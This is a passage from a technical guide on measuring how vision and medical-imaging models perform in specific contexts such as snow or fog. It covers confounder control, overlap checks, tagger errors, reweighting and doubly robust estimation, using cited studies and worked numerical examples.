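A larger dataset helps only if someone uses it to form the combinations. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. On average, the detectors missed people seen from the side 6.3 percentage points more often than those seen from behind, and 3.0 points more often than those seen from the front. To check whether size was responsible, they repeated the analysis on pedestrians at least 110 pixels tall, about half of the total, and every gap stayed in the same direction.

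The paper calls the influence of size negligible, which slightly understates it. The average gap between front and side views changed by 1.2 points, or 40% of the original 3.0. The check also controls for only one condition, using a single cut.

As with snow, the occlusion label mixes a possible confounder, such as a parked car, with a consequence of the context. The dataset counts a joint as occluded even when the pedestrian's own body hides it, which happens more in some poses than in others. This complicates using occlusion as the second condition, even though hiding a lower-body joint raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 points.

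*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) examined skin tone together with lighting, using FACET, a dataset with annotated people. In images where all the annotated people had the same skin tone, the detector did better on people with darker skin by every measure except its confidence in correct detections. It may therefore be worth listing who else is in the picture as a condition too.

To control for many conditions at once, one can replace the strata with a fitted model. In their controlled evaluation, Pfohl and colleagues use weights proportional to the probability of belonging to a group given the control variables. For the detector, this would be the probability that an image shows snow given the hour, camera, city and pedestrian's size. A statistical model can estimate that probability without ten images for every combination because it assumes that the conditions combine in some regular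 way, but the result then depends on that assumption. For example, the model can assign a plausible probability of snow to a combination that never occurs with snow, where a table of strata would show an empty cell. Pfohl and colleagues advise choosing the control variables from knowledge of how the data arose.

### Hip fractures and hospital scanners

Matching is another way to control for many conditions. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used it in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* to find out how a model recognized hip fractures in X-rays from a New York hospital system. The confounders in that study are correlated with the label, a fracture, rather than with a context, but the problem of choosing them is the same.

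The researchers chose 20 variables. One was the fracture itself, and five described the patient: age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall. The other 14 described how the hospital took and handled the image, including the scanner, the department and the priority of the order. Some variables came from research on fracture risk and others from earlier studies of what image models can learn. The researchers left out hundreds of other fields in the image files because they were technical details or were closely correlated with variables already on the list.

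A model could predict all 20 variables from the X-ray better than chance, and it identified the scanner almost perfectly. Most of the patient and hospital variables were also associated with fracture, so a model had many indirect clues it could use.

The fracture model had an AUC of 0.78 on the full test set of 5,970 images. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random image with a fracture above a random image without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Badgeley and colleagues then kept all 207 fracture images and used four methods to choose a similar number of images without a fracture. For the matched sets, they paired each fracture case with the remaining non-fracture case that differed least from it across all the chosen variables.

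| Images without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---:|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model had no detectable skill left. Most people would adjust for age and sex first, but that made almost no difference, so anyone who stopped there would have concluded that the model really recognized fractures.

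The result applies to a fairly weak model. It was trained on only 572 images with a fracture, its input X-rays were 299 × 299 pixels, and its final stage used ten summary numbers per image. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on an earlier model by Gale and colleagues, which first located the hip joint and then examined it at much higher resolution. Its AUC stayed at 0.99 even after full matching. This test was less strict because there were fewer variables to match on, but it shows that matching doesn't destroy the performance of every model.

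For the snow detector, the equivalents of the scanner would be the camera, the car and the labeling team. These are easy to forget because they have nothing to do with pedestrians or weather.

### Errors in the context labels

So far, we have assumed that we know which images show the context. Few datasets record contexts such as fog, so developers often use another model to tag the images. When the context is rare, even a good tagger can make the performance estimate nearly worthless.

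Suppose that 100 of 10,000 test images show fog. The tagger has a recall of 90%, meaning that it tags 90 of the 100, and it wrongly tags 2% of the other 9,900 images, which is 198. It therefore tags 288 images, of which only 90 show fog. Its precision, the share of tagged images that are right, is 31%. If the tested model is right on 60% of the foggy images and 92% of the others, its measured accuracy in "fog" is

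$$\frac{90\times 0.60+198\times 0.92}{288}=82\%.$$

The 32-point shortfall is measured as only 10 points, largely because fog is rare in the images. If 1,000 of the images showed fog, the same tagger would have a precision of 83%, and the measured accuracy would be about 65%.

#### What taggers achieve

In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured how well CLIP tags pedestrians in three collections of road and railway images. They cropped each pedestrian from the images, discarded the smallest crops, and checked 60 tagged examples per attribute by hand.

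| CLIP's tag | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Female | 84–97% | 87–95% |
| Young | 42–69% | 93–97% |
| Dark skin | 55–82% | 71–92% |
| Bright clothing | 79–85% | 23–66% |
| Blurry | 63–87% | 42–87% |

Each range covers the three collections. The same tag can be fairly reliable in one collection and poor in another, so a developer has to measure the tagger on the images they plan to use. The test conditions were also favorable, since tiny pedestrians are harder to tag. Newer and larger models may well do better, but with a context as rare as the fog, a false-positive rate of 1% would still produce 99 wrong tags for every 90 right ones.

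A more accurate tagger does not always give a better estimate of a gap in performance. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, tested this with census records instead of images. They measured how much more often an income model recognized high earners of one gender than of the other. The true gap was 11.5 points. They then estimated the gap using genders guessed by each of seven classifiers. The least accurate classifier, which was right 82.7% of the time, gave the closest estimate, 12.0 points. Another, which was right 83.8% of the time, gave 20.5 points. The quality of the estimate depends on which people a tagger gets wrong and whether the tested model also tends to fail on them.

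#### Correcting the figure

If the tagger's precision $p$ is known, one can subtract the contribution of the wrongly tagged images:

$$a_{\text{context}}=\frac{a_{\text{tagged}}-(1-p)\,a_{\text{other}}}{p}.$$

Here $a_{\text{other}}$ is the accuracy outside the context. Accuracy on the untagged images approximates it well, because only 10 of the 9,712 show fog. With the example's figures, the estimate is (82% − 0.6875 × 92%) / 0.3125 = 60%, which matches the true value.

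Dividing by $p$ also magnifies every error about threefold. If the company estimated precision by checking 60 of the tagged images, it could easily get 25% or 37% instead of 31%, and the corrected accuracy would then be 52% or 65%, respectively.

Gannamaneni and colleagues use a fuller version that also accounts for images the tag missed. It divides by the share of tagged images that have the attribute plus the share of untagged images that lack it, minus one. For "blurry" in BDD100K, these shares were 71% and 48%, so the divisor was 0.19, which magnifies errors about fivefold. When the divisor is close to zero, the tag carries almost no information about the attribute, and their method discards the result.

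Both versions assume that the tested model does equally well on correctly and wrongly tagged images of the same kind. This assumption often fails because darkness or blur can confuse both the tagging model and the tested model. Suppose the 198 wrongly tagged images are hazy night scenes on which the tested model is right 80% of the time, not 92%. The measured accuracy is then about 74%, and the correction lowers it to 34%, far below the true 60%.

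The method had mixed success on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with hand-made labels against which the estimates could be checked. The tested model often failed to report a person when the person wore a hat. For women in hats, the error rate was 38% according to CLIP's tags, 61% after correction and 69% according to the hand-made labels. For people in hats without beards, the figures were 33%, 69% and 51%, so the corrected estimate was about as far above the hand-labelled rate as the uncorrected one was below it.

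#### Checking by hand

When a context is rare, it is usually better to look at every tagged image. In the example, that means looking at 288 images instead of 10,000, and it removes all 198 wrongly tagged images without any assumption about them. The remaining risk comes from the ten foggy images that the tagger missed. If these show only light fog and the model gets nine of them right, its accuracy on the other 90 is 56.7%, compared with 60% on all 100.

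Finding out how many images the tagger missed is harder. A random sample of 60 untagged images, the number that Gannamaneni and colleagues checked per attribute, would contain a foggy one only about 6% of the time. Checking the images that the tagger came closest to tagging makes more sense, as does lowering its threshold and having people remove the additional wrong tags. Awasthi and colleagues also propose choosing which cases to label by hand, and found that this gave an accurate estimate with far fewer labels than other approaches. They proved that a tagger cannot give a meaningful estimate of the gap without some cases for which both the true group and the right answer are known.

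Errors in the confounders need the same attention. Suppose a tagger confuses day and night in 10% of the original detector's images, in both directions. The cell for snow by day loses 10 of its 100 images and gains 90 of the 900 taken at night, so half of its images are now night images. Its measured detection rate falls from 90% to 80%. With the target mix still at 71% day and 29% night, standardised accuracy in snow falls from 84.2% to 77.2%, and the gap with clear weather grows from 6.5 points to about 14. Using the time stamps in the image files instead of the tagger would have avoided these errors.

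## Checking overlap before estimating

Once the test images carry labels for the context and the confounders, the company can check whether they include the comparisons that a standardised figure needs. This takes only labels and counts, so it can come before anyone looks at a detection rate. Schomaker (2020), in *Regression and Causality*, requires overlap only in the confounder strata that occur. For a context $c$ and a target mix $q(s)$, this means

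$$P(C=c\mid S=s)>0\quad\text{for every stratum } s \text{ with } q(s)>0.$$

Overlap is needed only in the strata that appear in the target mix. If a delivery company never drives at night, it can estimate performance in snow without any night images. A stratum in which it always snows can also be used to estimate performance in snow, but it has no clear-weather images to compare with. This is why studies that compare two treatments also require the probability of treatment to be below 1 in each stratum.

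### Structural gaps and chance gaps

An empty cell is a structural gap if the combination cannot occur in the population sampled, and a chance gap if it can occur but is absent from the sample. Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart (2021), in *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing*, call the first a fundamental violation of positivity and the second a practical one.

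Suppose a security camera switches to infrared only after dark. If infrared is the context and time of day is the confounder, the cell for daytime infrared images is a structural gap, which more images from that camera will never fill. An empty cell can also be a chance gap, which more data of the same kind will eventually fill. For example, if 1 in 5,000 of a car's images shows fog at dusk, a test set of 10,000 images would contain two of them on average, but about 14% of such test sets would contain none. With 30,000 images, the chance of an empty cell falls to about 0.25%.

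Wolf and colleagues name business rules and regulations as typical causes of structural gaps. If a safety rule keeps the company's cars off the road whenever it snows by day, the cell for snow by day is a structural gap in the company's data, even if such weather is common. Another winter under the same rule would add snow images only from the night. Im and Cho (2023) state more generally in *Active & Passive Causal Inference* that assumptions such as positivity must hold when the data are collected, not when they are analyzed.

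Counts alone are rarely enough to tell which kind of gap a cell is. If none of the 300 images in a stratum shows snow, the true share of snow there could still be as high as about 1%, since the upper end of the 95% interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of images. Finding out usually requires asking the people who collected the images.

### From counts to the effective sample size

The first check is to tabulate the context against the strata. For snow in the pedestrian example, adding a few columns to this table provides most of the information needed for the next checks.

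| Stratum | Snow images | All images | Probability of snow | Share of target mix | Share of snow images | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Day | 100 | 7,100 | 1.4% | 71% | 10% | 7.1 |
| Night | 900 | 2,900 | 31.0% | 29% | 90% | 0.32 |

Neither cell is empty, so the company can go on.

The second check uses the propensity score, which is the probability of the context given the confounders. With one confounder, the score is the share of snow images in each stratum, but with a dozen it comes from a fitted model, as in Pfohl and colleagues' controlled evaluation. One then compares the predicted probabilities for the snow images with those for the clear ones. Overlap is missing wherever only one group has images with a given predicted probability.

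Wolf and colleagues automated this comparison. Their method sorts the predicted probabilities into 100 equal bins and looks for bins that contain cases from only one group. It then tests whether the two groups' shares of such a bin differ by more than chance would explain, correcting for the number of tests. In a trial on a software company's email campaign, the method found the gap they had created by removing one segment of customers from the group that had received the emails. These customers had accounts 1,500 to 1,800 days old, and their last email was less than 50 days ago.

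That is a single demonstration, and the test has a weakness when the context is rare. Suppose a bin holds 500 clear images and no snow images. If the true probability of snow under those conditions is 0.5%, a bin of 500 images would contain no snow about 8% of the time. But the test compares 500 of 9,000 clear images with 0 of 1,000 snow images, a difference far too large to be chance, so it flags the bin. The two groups do differ there, but only because snow is rare under those conditions. Wolf and colleagues intend the test to pick out structural gaps, where snow is impossible, but a significant result doesn't establish that a gap is structural.

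**The largest weight.** An image's weight is its stratum's share of the target mix divided by the stratum's share of the context's images. If the target mix is that of the whole test set, as it is here, this is the same as

$$w_s=\frac{q(s)}{P(s\mid c)}=\frac{P(c)}{P(c\mid s)},$$

so a low probability of snow means a large weight. By day it is 10% / 1.4% = 7.1. If the detector missed one more pedestrian in daytime snow, the standardised rate would fall by 0.71 points, whereas one more miss at night would lower it by only 0.03 points. If a fitted model gave one snow image a probability of 0.1%, that image would have a weight of 100 and would make up about a tenth of the result.

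**The effective sample size.** This figure converts the weights into a number of images. If every result has variance $\sigma^2$, a weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$, while an ordinary average of $n$ results has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the 1,000 snow images, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 5,134, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 5,134, or about 195 equally weighted images. The effective sample size of the 9,000 clear-weather images is about 8,770, because their mix is already close to the target.

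Written cell by cell, with $n_s$ for the number of the context's images in stratum $s$, the formula is

$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}}=\sum_s \frac{q(s)^2}{n_s}.$$

This version is useful for deciding what to film. Adding unlimited nighttime snow images would raise the effective sample size only from 195 to 198, but adding 100 daytime snow images would raise it to 383.

The assumption of equal variance is only roughly true. The detector's results vary less by day, when it finds 90% of pedestrians, than at night, when it finds 70%. Because the daytime results get most of the weight, the estimate in the example is somewhat more precise than the assumption implies, about as precise as one from 280 images drawn at random from the target mix.

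The table has to come first because the largest weight and the effective sample size can look good even when a cell is empty. Suppose the company had no snow images taken by day. The remaining 900 images would all have the same weight, 0.29, and the effective sample size would rise from 195 to 900, even though the company would know nothing about performance in 71% of the target mix. The average weight would reveal the problem, because it should be 1 but would be 0.29, the share of the target mix that those 900 images cover. Software that automatically rescales the weights to average 1 removes this warning.

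### Describing the missing images in words

A histogram of probabilities can show that some images lack counterparts, but not which ones. *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* objects to the common practice of dropping cases with extreme probabilities because nobody can then tell which cases the result still describes.

Wolf and colleagues fit a decision tree, which divides cases by simple rules about their recorded conditions, to separate the cases in flagged bins from the rest. They stop dividing a branch once more than 90% of its cases are flagged, or once it holds less than 1% of all the flagged cases. The rules along a branch then describe its cases. For the detector, the company could give its drivers a description such as "camera B, before 4 p.m., pedestrian less than 80 pixels tall".

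*Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification* uses a tree to build the strata in the first place. At each step, the method picks the confounder $X$ whose averages differ most between the groups, relative to its variation within them:

$$\frac{|\,\overline{X}_{\text{snow}}-\overline{X}_{\text{clear}}\,|}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(X_{\text{snow}})+\operatorname{Var}(X_{\text{clear}})}}.$$

For darkness, which appears in 90% of the snow images and 22% of the clear ones, this gives 1.32. The method keeps splitting the images until the remaining differences or the groups become small, then removes splits that lack statistical support. Finally, it marks the strata with too little overlap and leaves them out of the estimate, so the rules that define those strata describe the excluded population.

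Neither tree accounts for whether a condition affects the detector, so the company should give the trees only the conditions already chosen as confounders. Otherwise, a tree might split on the cars' registration numbers and show a lack of overlap that is irrelevant to performance.

### How added conditions reduce overlap

Wolf and colleagues cite D'Amour, Ding and colleagues' *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2021) for the point that overlap violations become more common as the number of confounders grows. This happens even if each confounder differs only modestly between the groups.

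Suppose snow and clear images differ in several independent yes-or-no conditions, each present in 60% of the snow images and 40% of the clear ones. Take the clear-weather mix as the target. For each condition, a snow image that has it gets a factor of 0.4/0.6 in its weight, and a snow image that lacks it gets a factor of 0.6/0.4. The average of the squared factor is

$$0.6\times\left(\tfrac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2+0.4\times\left(\tfrac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^2\approx 1.167.$$

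The factors multiply, so with $k$ conditions the effective sample size is about $n/1.167^k$. This is what happens to 1,000 snow images:

| Conditions | Effective sample size |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 463 |
| 10 | 214 |
| 20 | 46 |
| 30 | 10 |

Every combination in this example is possible, so overlap formally holds throughout. But the more conditions one adds, the better they jointly predict the weather, and the fewer snow images resemble typical clear ones. Real conditions are often correlated, as darkness and low contrast are, so overlap usually shrinks more slowly than in the table. High classifier accuracy is a bad sign in the second check, because if a model can predict snow almost perfectly from the confounders, almost no snow images have comparable clear ones.

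### Embeddings that reveal the context

Controlling for an embedding instead of a dozen labeled conditions saves a lot of labeling, but it leaves the clear images with no counterparts in snow. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a vision network summarizes an image. It reflects viewpoint, crowding and light, but it also reflects the snow, so the probability of snow given the embedding is close to 0 or 1.

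The usual checks may not show this. Suppose a model can predict from the embedding with certainty whether it is snowing. Every snow image then has a probability of 1 and a weight of 10% / 100% = 0.1. Because the weights are all equal, the effective sample size is 1,000 and the adjusted detection rate is the same as the raw rate, 72%. The company might conclude that darkness had made no difference. The average weight again shows the problem. It is 0.1 instead of 1 because the snow images represent only themselves.

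Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational Data*, call the problem visual treatment leakage. By their definition, an embedding leaks if it contains information about the treatment beyond what the true confounders account for. They used 232,089 Instagram posts to study whether darker skin in beauty pictures changes the number of likes. The standard approach they examined predicts likes and skin tone from the controls, subtracts each prediction from the actual value, and relates the two residuals. If the controls are an ordinary embedding, they can predict skin tone so well that little variation is left for estimating its effect. The prediction of likes can also absorb part of that effect.

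Liu and colleagues tested this by combining real embeddings with artificial outcomes, so they knew the true effect. Controlling for the leaky embedding gave a typical error of 0.317, compared with 0.168 for no controls. Their own method, which trains on pairs of original and recolored pictures to make the embedding insensitive to skin tone, had an error of 0.052. Because they had added extra leakage to the ordinary embeddings, these results show that leakage can make adjusting less accurate than not adjusting, but not how often it does.

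Their diagnostic is the $R^2$ of the model that predicts the outcome from the controls, measured on held-out data. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. On the Instagram posts, it was −0.003 with the ordinary embedding and 0.626 with theirs. The estimated effect of darker skin shrank from −1,455 likes to −522 (95% interval −1,070 to 26).

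A negative $R^2$ is a reason to distrust the controls, but −0.003 is practically zero, and a few posts with enormous numbers of likes could also produce it. A positive value is not much reassurance, because in another of Liu and colleagues' tests, a version of their method reached an $R^2$ of 0.90 even though its embeddings of the original and recolored pictures still differed as much as they had without that training. They take this to mean that the embeddings still contained information about skin tone. They also trained their embedding to predict likes, which would itself tend to raise the $R^2$.

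For a detector, measuring how well the proposed controls predict the context is more direct. In that study, the ordinary embedding predicted skin tone with an $R^2$ of only 0.251, so the leakage was partial. Snow is probably much easier to recognize from an embedding than whether someone's skin is just above or below a fixed darkness threshold. Recorded conditions such as the hour, the camera and the pedestrian's height in pixels are safer controls because they don't encode the rest of the image.

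### What poor overlap does to an estimate

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, simulated how poor overlap affects a performance estimate. Their simulation involves patients instead of images, but the problem has the same form. They evaluate a model that predicts each patient's risk if the patient never receives a certain treatment, but many patients in the validation data do start it. The method stops following these patients when they start treatment, and it gives the remaining patients more weight the less likely they were to stay untreated. Similarly, a snow image gets more weight the less likely snow was under its conditions.

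Keogh and van Geloven generated 1,000 validation sets of 3,000 patients for each scenario. In two scenarios, they made treatment so common that an average of 73 patients in one and 31 in the other were still untreated after the last of five visits. They compared the estimates with those from ideal validation sets in which nobody received the treatment.

One of the measures is the scaled Brier score, the percentage by which the model's squared error is lower than it would be if the model predicted the average risk for everyone. The true score was about 1.2%. The table gives the average error of the estimates (their bias) and the standard deviation of the errors, calculated from the reported standard errors. It also gives the bias in the AUC.

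| Scenario | Scaled Brier score: bias | Scaled Brier score: spread of errors | AUC: bias |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adequate overlap | −0.02 points | about 1 point | 0.000 |
| 73 untreated on average | 1.16 points | about 5 points | 0.021 |
| 31 untreated on average | 3.42 points | about 12 points | 0.054 |

With 31 untreated patients, the average estimate was nearly four times the true value, and a single estimate could easily be wrong by 12 points. The errors made the model look better than it was.

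The bias was smaller for two other measures, at most 0.007 for the ratio of observed to predicted risk and at most 0.002 for the C-index, another measure of ranking. The Brier score and the AUC in the table depend heavily on the few people who were still untreated at the end, which probably explains the difference. The estimates for patients who always received treatment also stayed accurate, because there were many such patients. Likewise, the company's figure for clear weather may be accurate even if its figure for snow is wrong.

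Every simulated patient had some chance of remaining untreated, so overlap held formally and the gaps arose by chance. Such gaps cause bias as well as random error. Suppose the company's test sets contained only three daytime snow images on average. About 5% of them would have none, and if the company averaged over the cells it had, the estimate in those cases would be the night rate of 70%. Over many test sets, the estimates would average 83.5%, not 84.2%.

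Poor overlap is still not a good reason to return to the raw figure. Keogh and van Geloven also tested scenarios that violated their other assumptions, such as the absence of unmeasured confounders. In 58 of 64 comparisons across all these scenarios, the weighted estimates were less biased than estimates from just the patients who happened to follow the strategy.

### Merging contexts in the training data

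Researchers have also applied the positivity condition to training. In 2021, *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* introduced CaaM, a module for image classifiers meant to focus them on the object rather than its background. Earlier methods split the training images by context and looked for features that worked in every split. This requires images of every class in each split, but some combinations, such as a fish in the sky, are hard to find. The usual solution was to merge contexts into larger splits that contained every class.

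The paper tested this on the animal photographs in NICO, an image dataset with labeled contexts. The accuracy of the split-based methods was fairly stable with two to four splits and dropped sharply when every context had its own split. But merging contexts can lead a model to ignore useful features. In the paper's example, all the birds photographed in the sky have their wings spread, so a model that learns to ignore whatever distinguishes the sky pictures may also learn to ignore wings. CaaM created its own splits and revised them during training instead of using fixed ones.

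The paper reported gains of 13.37% on rare contexts and 9.64% on frequent ones over the same network with an ordinary attention module. These are presumably relative gains, since overall accuracy rose only from 42.46% to 46.62%. The rare group included three contexts per animal that never appeared in its training images, so the gains seem to extend to combinations with no overlap in training. The network was small by current standards, but Qu and Xie found in 2025 that even the largest CLIP model they tested did much worse on unusual pairings.

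Merging strata in a test set involves a similar trade-off. Combining dusk with full darkness removes the empty cell for snow at dusk, but it puts dissimilar images in one stratum.

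## Reweighting the test results

To calculate the standardised detection rate, the company can either average the cells or weight the images. Both give the same number.

### Averaging cells and weighting images

The average for each weather condition is the sum of its detection rates, each weighted by the stratum's share of the target mix. This gives 0.71 × 90% + 0.29 × 70% = 84.2% for snow and 0.71 × 95% + 0.29 × 80% = 90.65% for clear weather.

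Reweighting uses the weights from the overlap check, which are 7.1 for each daytime snow image and 0.322 for each nighttime one. The detector found 90 people by day and 630 at night, so the weighted number of detections is 90 × 7.1 + 630 × 0.322 = 842. The weights of the 1,000 snow images add up to 1,000, so the rate is again 84.2%.

The two methods always agree. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the detector found the person in image $i$ and 0 if it didn't, $n_c$ the number of images in context $c$, and $a_{cs}$ the detection rate in a cell. A share $P(s\mid c)$ of the context's images falls in stratum $s$, and each of them has the weight $q(s)/P(s\mid c)$. Therefore

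$$\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_i w_i r_i=\sum_s P(s\mid c)\,\frac{q(s)}{P(s\mid c)}\,a_{cs}=\sum_s q(s)\,a_{cs}.$$

The share $P(s\mid c)$ cancels unless it is zero, in which case the weight doesn't exist. This is where the calculation needs overlap.

Averaging is easier to check by hand when there are only one or two conditions. Weighting is more practical when there are many conditions, or when the performance measure is something other than accuracy.

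| | Snow | Clear | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw detection rate | 72.0% | 91.7% | 19.7 points |
| Standard error | 1.4 points | 0.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Standardised detection rate | 84.2% | 90.65% | 6.45 points |
| Standard error | 2.2 points | 0.3 points | 2.2 points |

Standardising makes the figure for snow less precise. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_s q(s)^2\,\frac{a_{cs}(1-a_{cs})}{n_{cs}}},$$

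where $n_{cs}$ is the number of images in the cell. About 96% of the variance comes from the 100 daytime images. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 2.1 to 10.8 points, so snow probably does lower detection, but the company can't tell whether it does so by 3 points or by 10. This calculation treats the target mix as known. Estimating the mix from the 10,000 test images adds almost nothing to the error.

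### Weights from a fitted model

With a dozen conditions, the company would calculate each weight by dividing the overall share of snow by a fitted model's probability of snow. *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* describes these as stabilised weights. Plain weights have 1 in the numerator, and using the overall share instead narrows their range.

The target population may also be somewhere else entirely. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, considered an evaluator who has conditions and right answers for one population but only conditions for the target. The evaluator pools the two sets of cases and fits a model of $p(x)$, the probability that a case with conditions $x$ comes from the test set. Each test image then gets the weight

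$$\frac{1-p(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Suppose the delivery company from the earlier example supplies the times of 5,000 encounters with pedestrians, 4,500 by day and 500 at night. It doesn't have to label any photographs. Pooling these encounters with the snow images gives 4,600 daytime cases, of which 100 are test images, so each daytime test image has a weight of 4,500/100 = 45. Each nighttime test image has a weight of 500/900 ≈ 0.56. The weighted detections add up to 4,400, which is 88% of 5,000, the same figure as before.

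Morrison and colleagues used this approach to estimate how well a lung cancer model built from a screening trial would perform in the whole US population eligible for screening. They took the conditions for this target population from a national health survey.

Besides overlap, the method assumes that cases with the same recorded conditions have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations. This assumption would fail for the detector if the delivery company's vans had a worse camera and the recorded conditions didn't include camera type.

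#### Normalising

Weights from a fitted model may not add up to the right total. Suppose the model estimates the probability of snow by day at 1.1% instead of 1.4%. Each daytime snow image then has a weight of 9.1, and the weighted detections add up to 1,021 for 1,000 images, which gives a detection rate of 102%.

Dividing by the sum of the weights, 1,199, gives 85.2%. This is called normalising, and the method is known as the Hájek estimator. Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, note that this estimator can have a small bias but generally varies less than the version without normalising. The company should still look at the average weight first, as in the overlap check.

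### Clipping

Clipping prevents very large weights by limiting either the weights or the probabilities used to compute them. The term "trimming" is confusing because *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* uses it for removing cases with extreme probabilities, whereas *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* uses it for capping the weights, for example by setting the largest 1% to the 99th percentile.

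Here is what capping does to the snow figure, with the weights normalised afterwards:

| Largest weight allowed | Estimate for snow | Standard error | Daytime share of the total weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No cap | 84.2% | 2.2 points | 71% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 2.0 points | 63% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 1.5 points | 41% |
| 1 | 75.1% | 1.4 points | 26% |

A lower cap makes the estimate steadier and moves it towards the raw 72%. Each cap also changes the target mix that the estimate describes. With a cap of 2, for instance, the company would be estimating performance for someone who drives 41% of the time by day, perhaps without realising it.

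*Impact of Near-Positivity Violations on IPTW-Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* found the same trade-off in simulated medical data. The researchers estimated survival curves from 1,000 datasets without capping the weights, with caps at the 1st and 99th percentiles, and with caps at the 5th and 95th. Capping made the estimates vary less between datasets but added bias, because the large weights often belonged to patients from groups in which going untreated was rare, and accurate estimates depended on those patients' data.

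Capping is a poor choice for the snow images, because 100 images share the large weight and the detection rate differs a lot between strata. It makes more sense when two or three images have enormous weights because a fitted model gave them implausibly small probabilities. In either case, reporting the estimate for several caps is useful, because a change of several points shows that the result depends partly on the choice of cap.

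Capping the weights doesn't fix a weight model that omits an important condition. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* simulated 10,000 datasets for each setting, some with a weight model that omitted a confounder affecting who entered the study. Weighting removed the bias when the weight model was correct. When the model was wrong, weighting still reduced the bias if the risk factor under study strongly affected selection, but if that effect was weak, weighting left more bias than not weighting.

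### Adding a model of the results

One can also model the test results, rather than how the conditions differ between populations. An outcome model $h(x)$ predicts the probability that the detector finds a pedestrian in snow under conditions $x$. Averaging its predictions over the target cases gives another estimate of the detection rate in those cases.

Weighting is valid if the model behind the weights is right, and the outcome model's estimate is valid if $h$ is right. A doubly robust estimator combines them and is valid if either is right. In Morrison and colleagues' version, applied to the detector, it is

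$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{j\in\text{target}}h(x_j)+\sum_{i\in\text{test}}\frac{1-p(x_i)}{p(x_i)}\bigl(r_i-h(x_i)\bigr)\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of target cases. The first sum is the outcome model's estimate. The second uses the weighted test images to correct the outcome model's errors.

Suppose an outcome model ignores the time of day and predicts 72% for every snow image. Its estimate for the original target mix is then 72%. The detector does 18 points better than predicted by day and 2 points worse at night. With the right weights, the correction is 0.71 × 18 − 0.29 × 2 = 12.2 points, which raises the estimate to 84.2%.

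If the outcome model's predictions of 90% by day and 70% at night are correct but every image gets the same weight, the outcome model's estimate is already 84.2%. The correction is zero because the outcome model's errors average out within each stratum. If neither the outcome model nor the weights account for the time of day, the estimate stays at 72%.

Both models will usually be somewhat wrong, but the combined estimator still helps because its error depends on the product of their errors. Suppose the outcome model predicts 85% by day instead of 90%, and the weights give daytime images 64% of the total instead of 71%. The outcome model alone gives 80.65% and weighting alone gives 82.8%. The combination gives 83.85%, which is 0.35 points below the true value of 84.2%.

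Morrison and colleagues show that this property also lets evaluators use flexible machine-learning methods for both models. With only weighting or only an outcome model, such methods often approach the truth too slowly for the usual confidence intervals to be valid. With the combined estimator, the intervals can still be valid if the product of the two models' errors shrinks fast enough. For very flexible methods, the evaluator should fit the models on one part of the data and apply them to another.

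Zhang and colleagues compared four doubly robust methods to weighting and outcome regression in two simulation studies. The doubly robust methods, particularly a regression that uses the inverse probabilities as weights, protected better against misspecified models. However, *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) warns that combining a wrong outcome model with highly variable weights can do worse than using that model alone. None of these estimators corrects for unmeasured confounders.

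In the snow example, all the methods give 84.2%, because the outcome model would reproduce the rates in the four cells and the weights would reproduce their counts. The methods differ only when the company has so many conditions, or such finely graded ones, that it has to make assumptions about how the conditions combine.

### Uncertainty when images are related

The standard error formula above works for a few strata with independent images. For more complicated estimates, the usual tool is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the test images, with replacement, and recalculates the weighted figure. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results serves as an interval.

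Ideally, each repetition also refits the model used to estimate the weights. Pfohl and colleagues kept the estimated weights fixed through 10,000 repetitions, which is faster but leaves out the uncertainty in the weights.

Fixed weights can inflate the standard error if they aren't normalised. Suppose the company draws samples from the 1,000 snow images with the weights fixed at 7.1 and 0.322. One sample might contain 110 daytime images and another 90, so the total weight would vary a lot, and the standard error would be 6.2 points. Normalising the weights within each sample brings it back to about 2.2 points.

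A more serious problem is that test images often come in groups, such as frames from one drive or X-rays of one patient. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same person half a second later. The bootstrap should draw whole drives or patients, because drawing single images treats near-copies as independent evidence.

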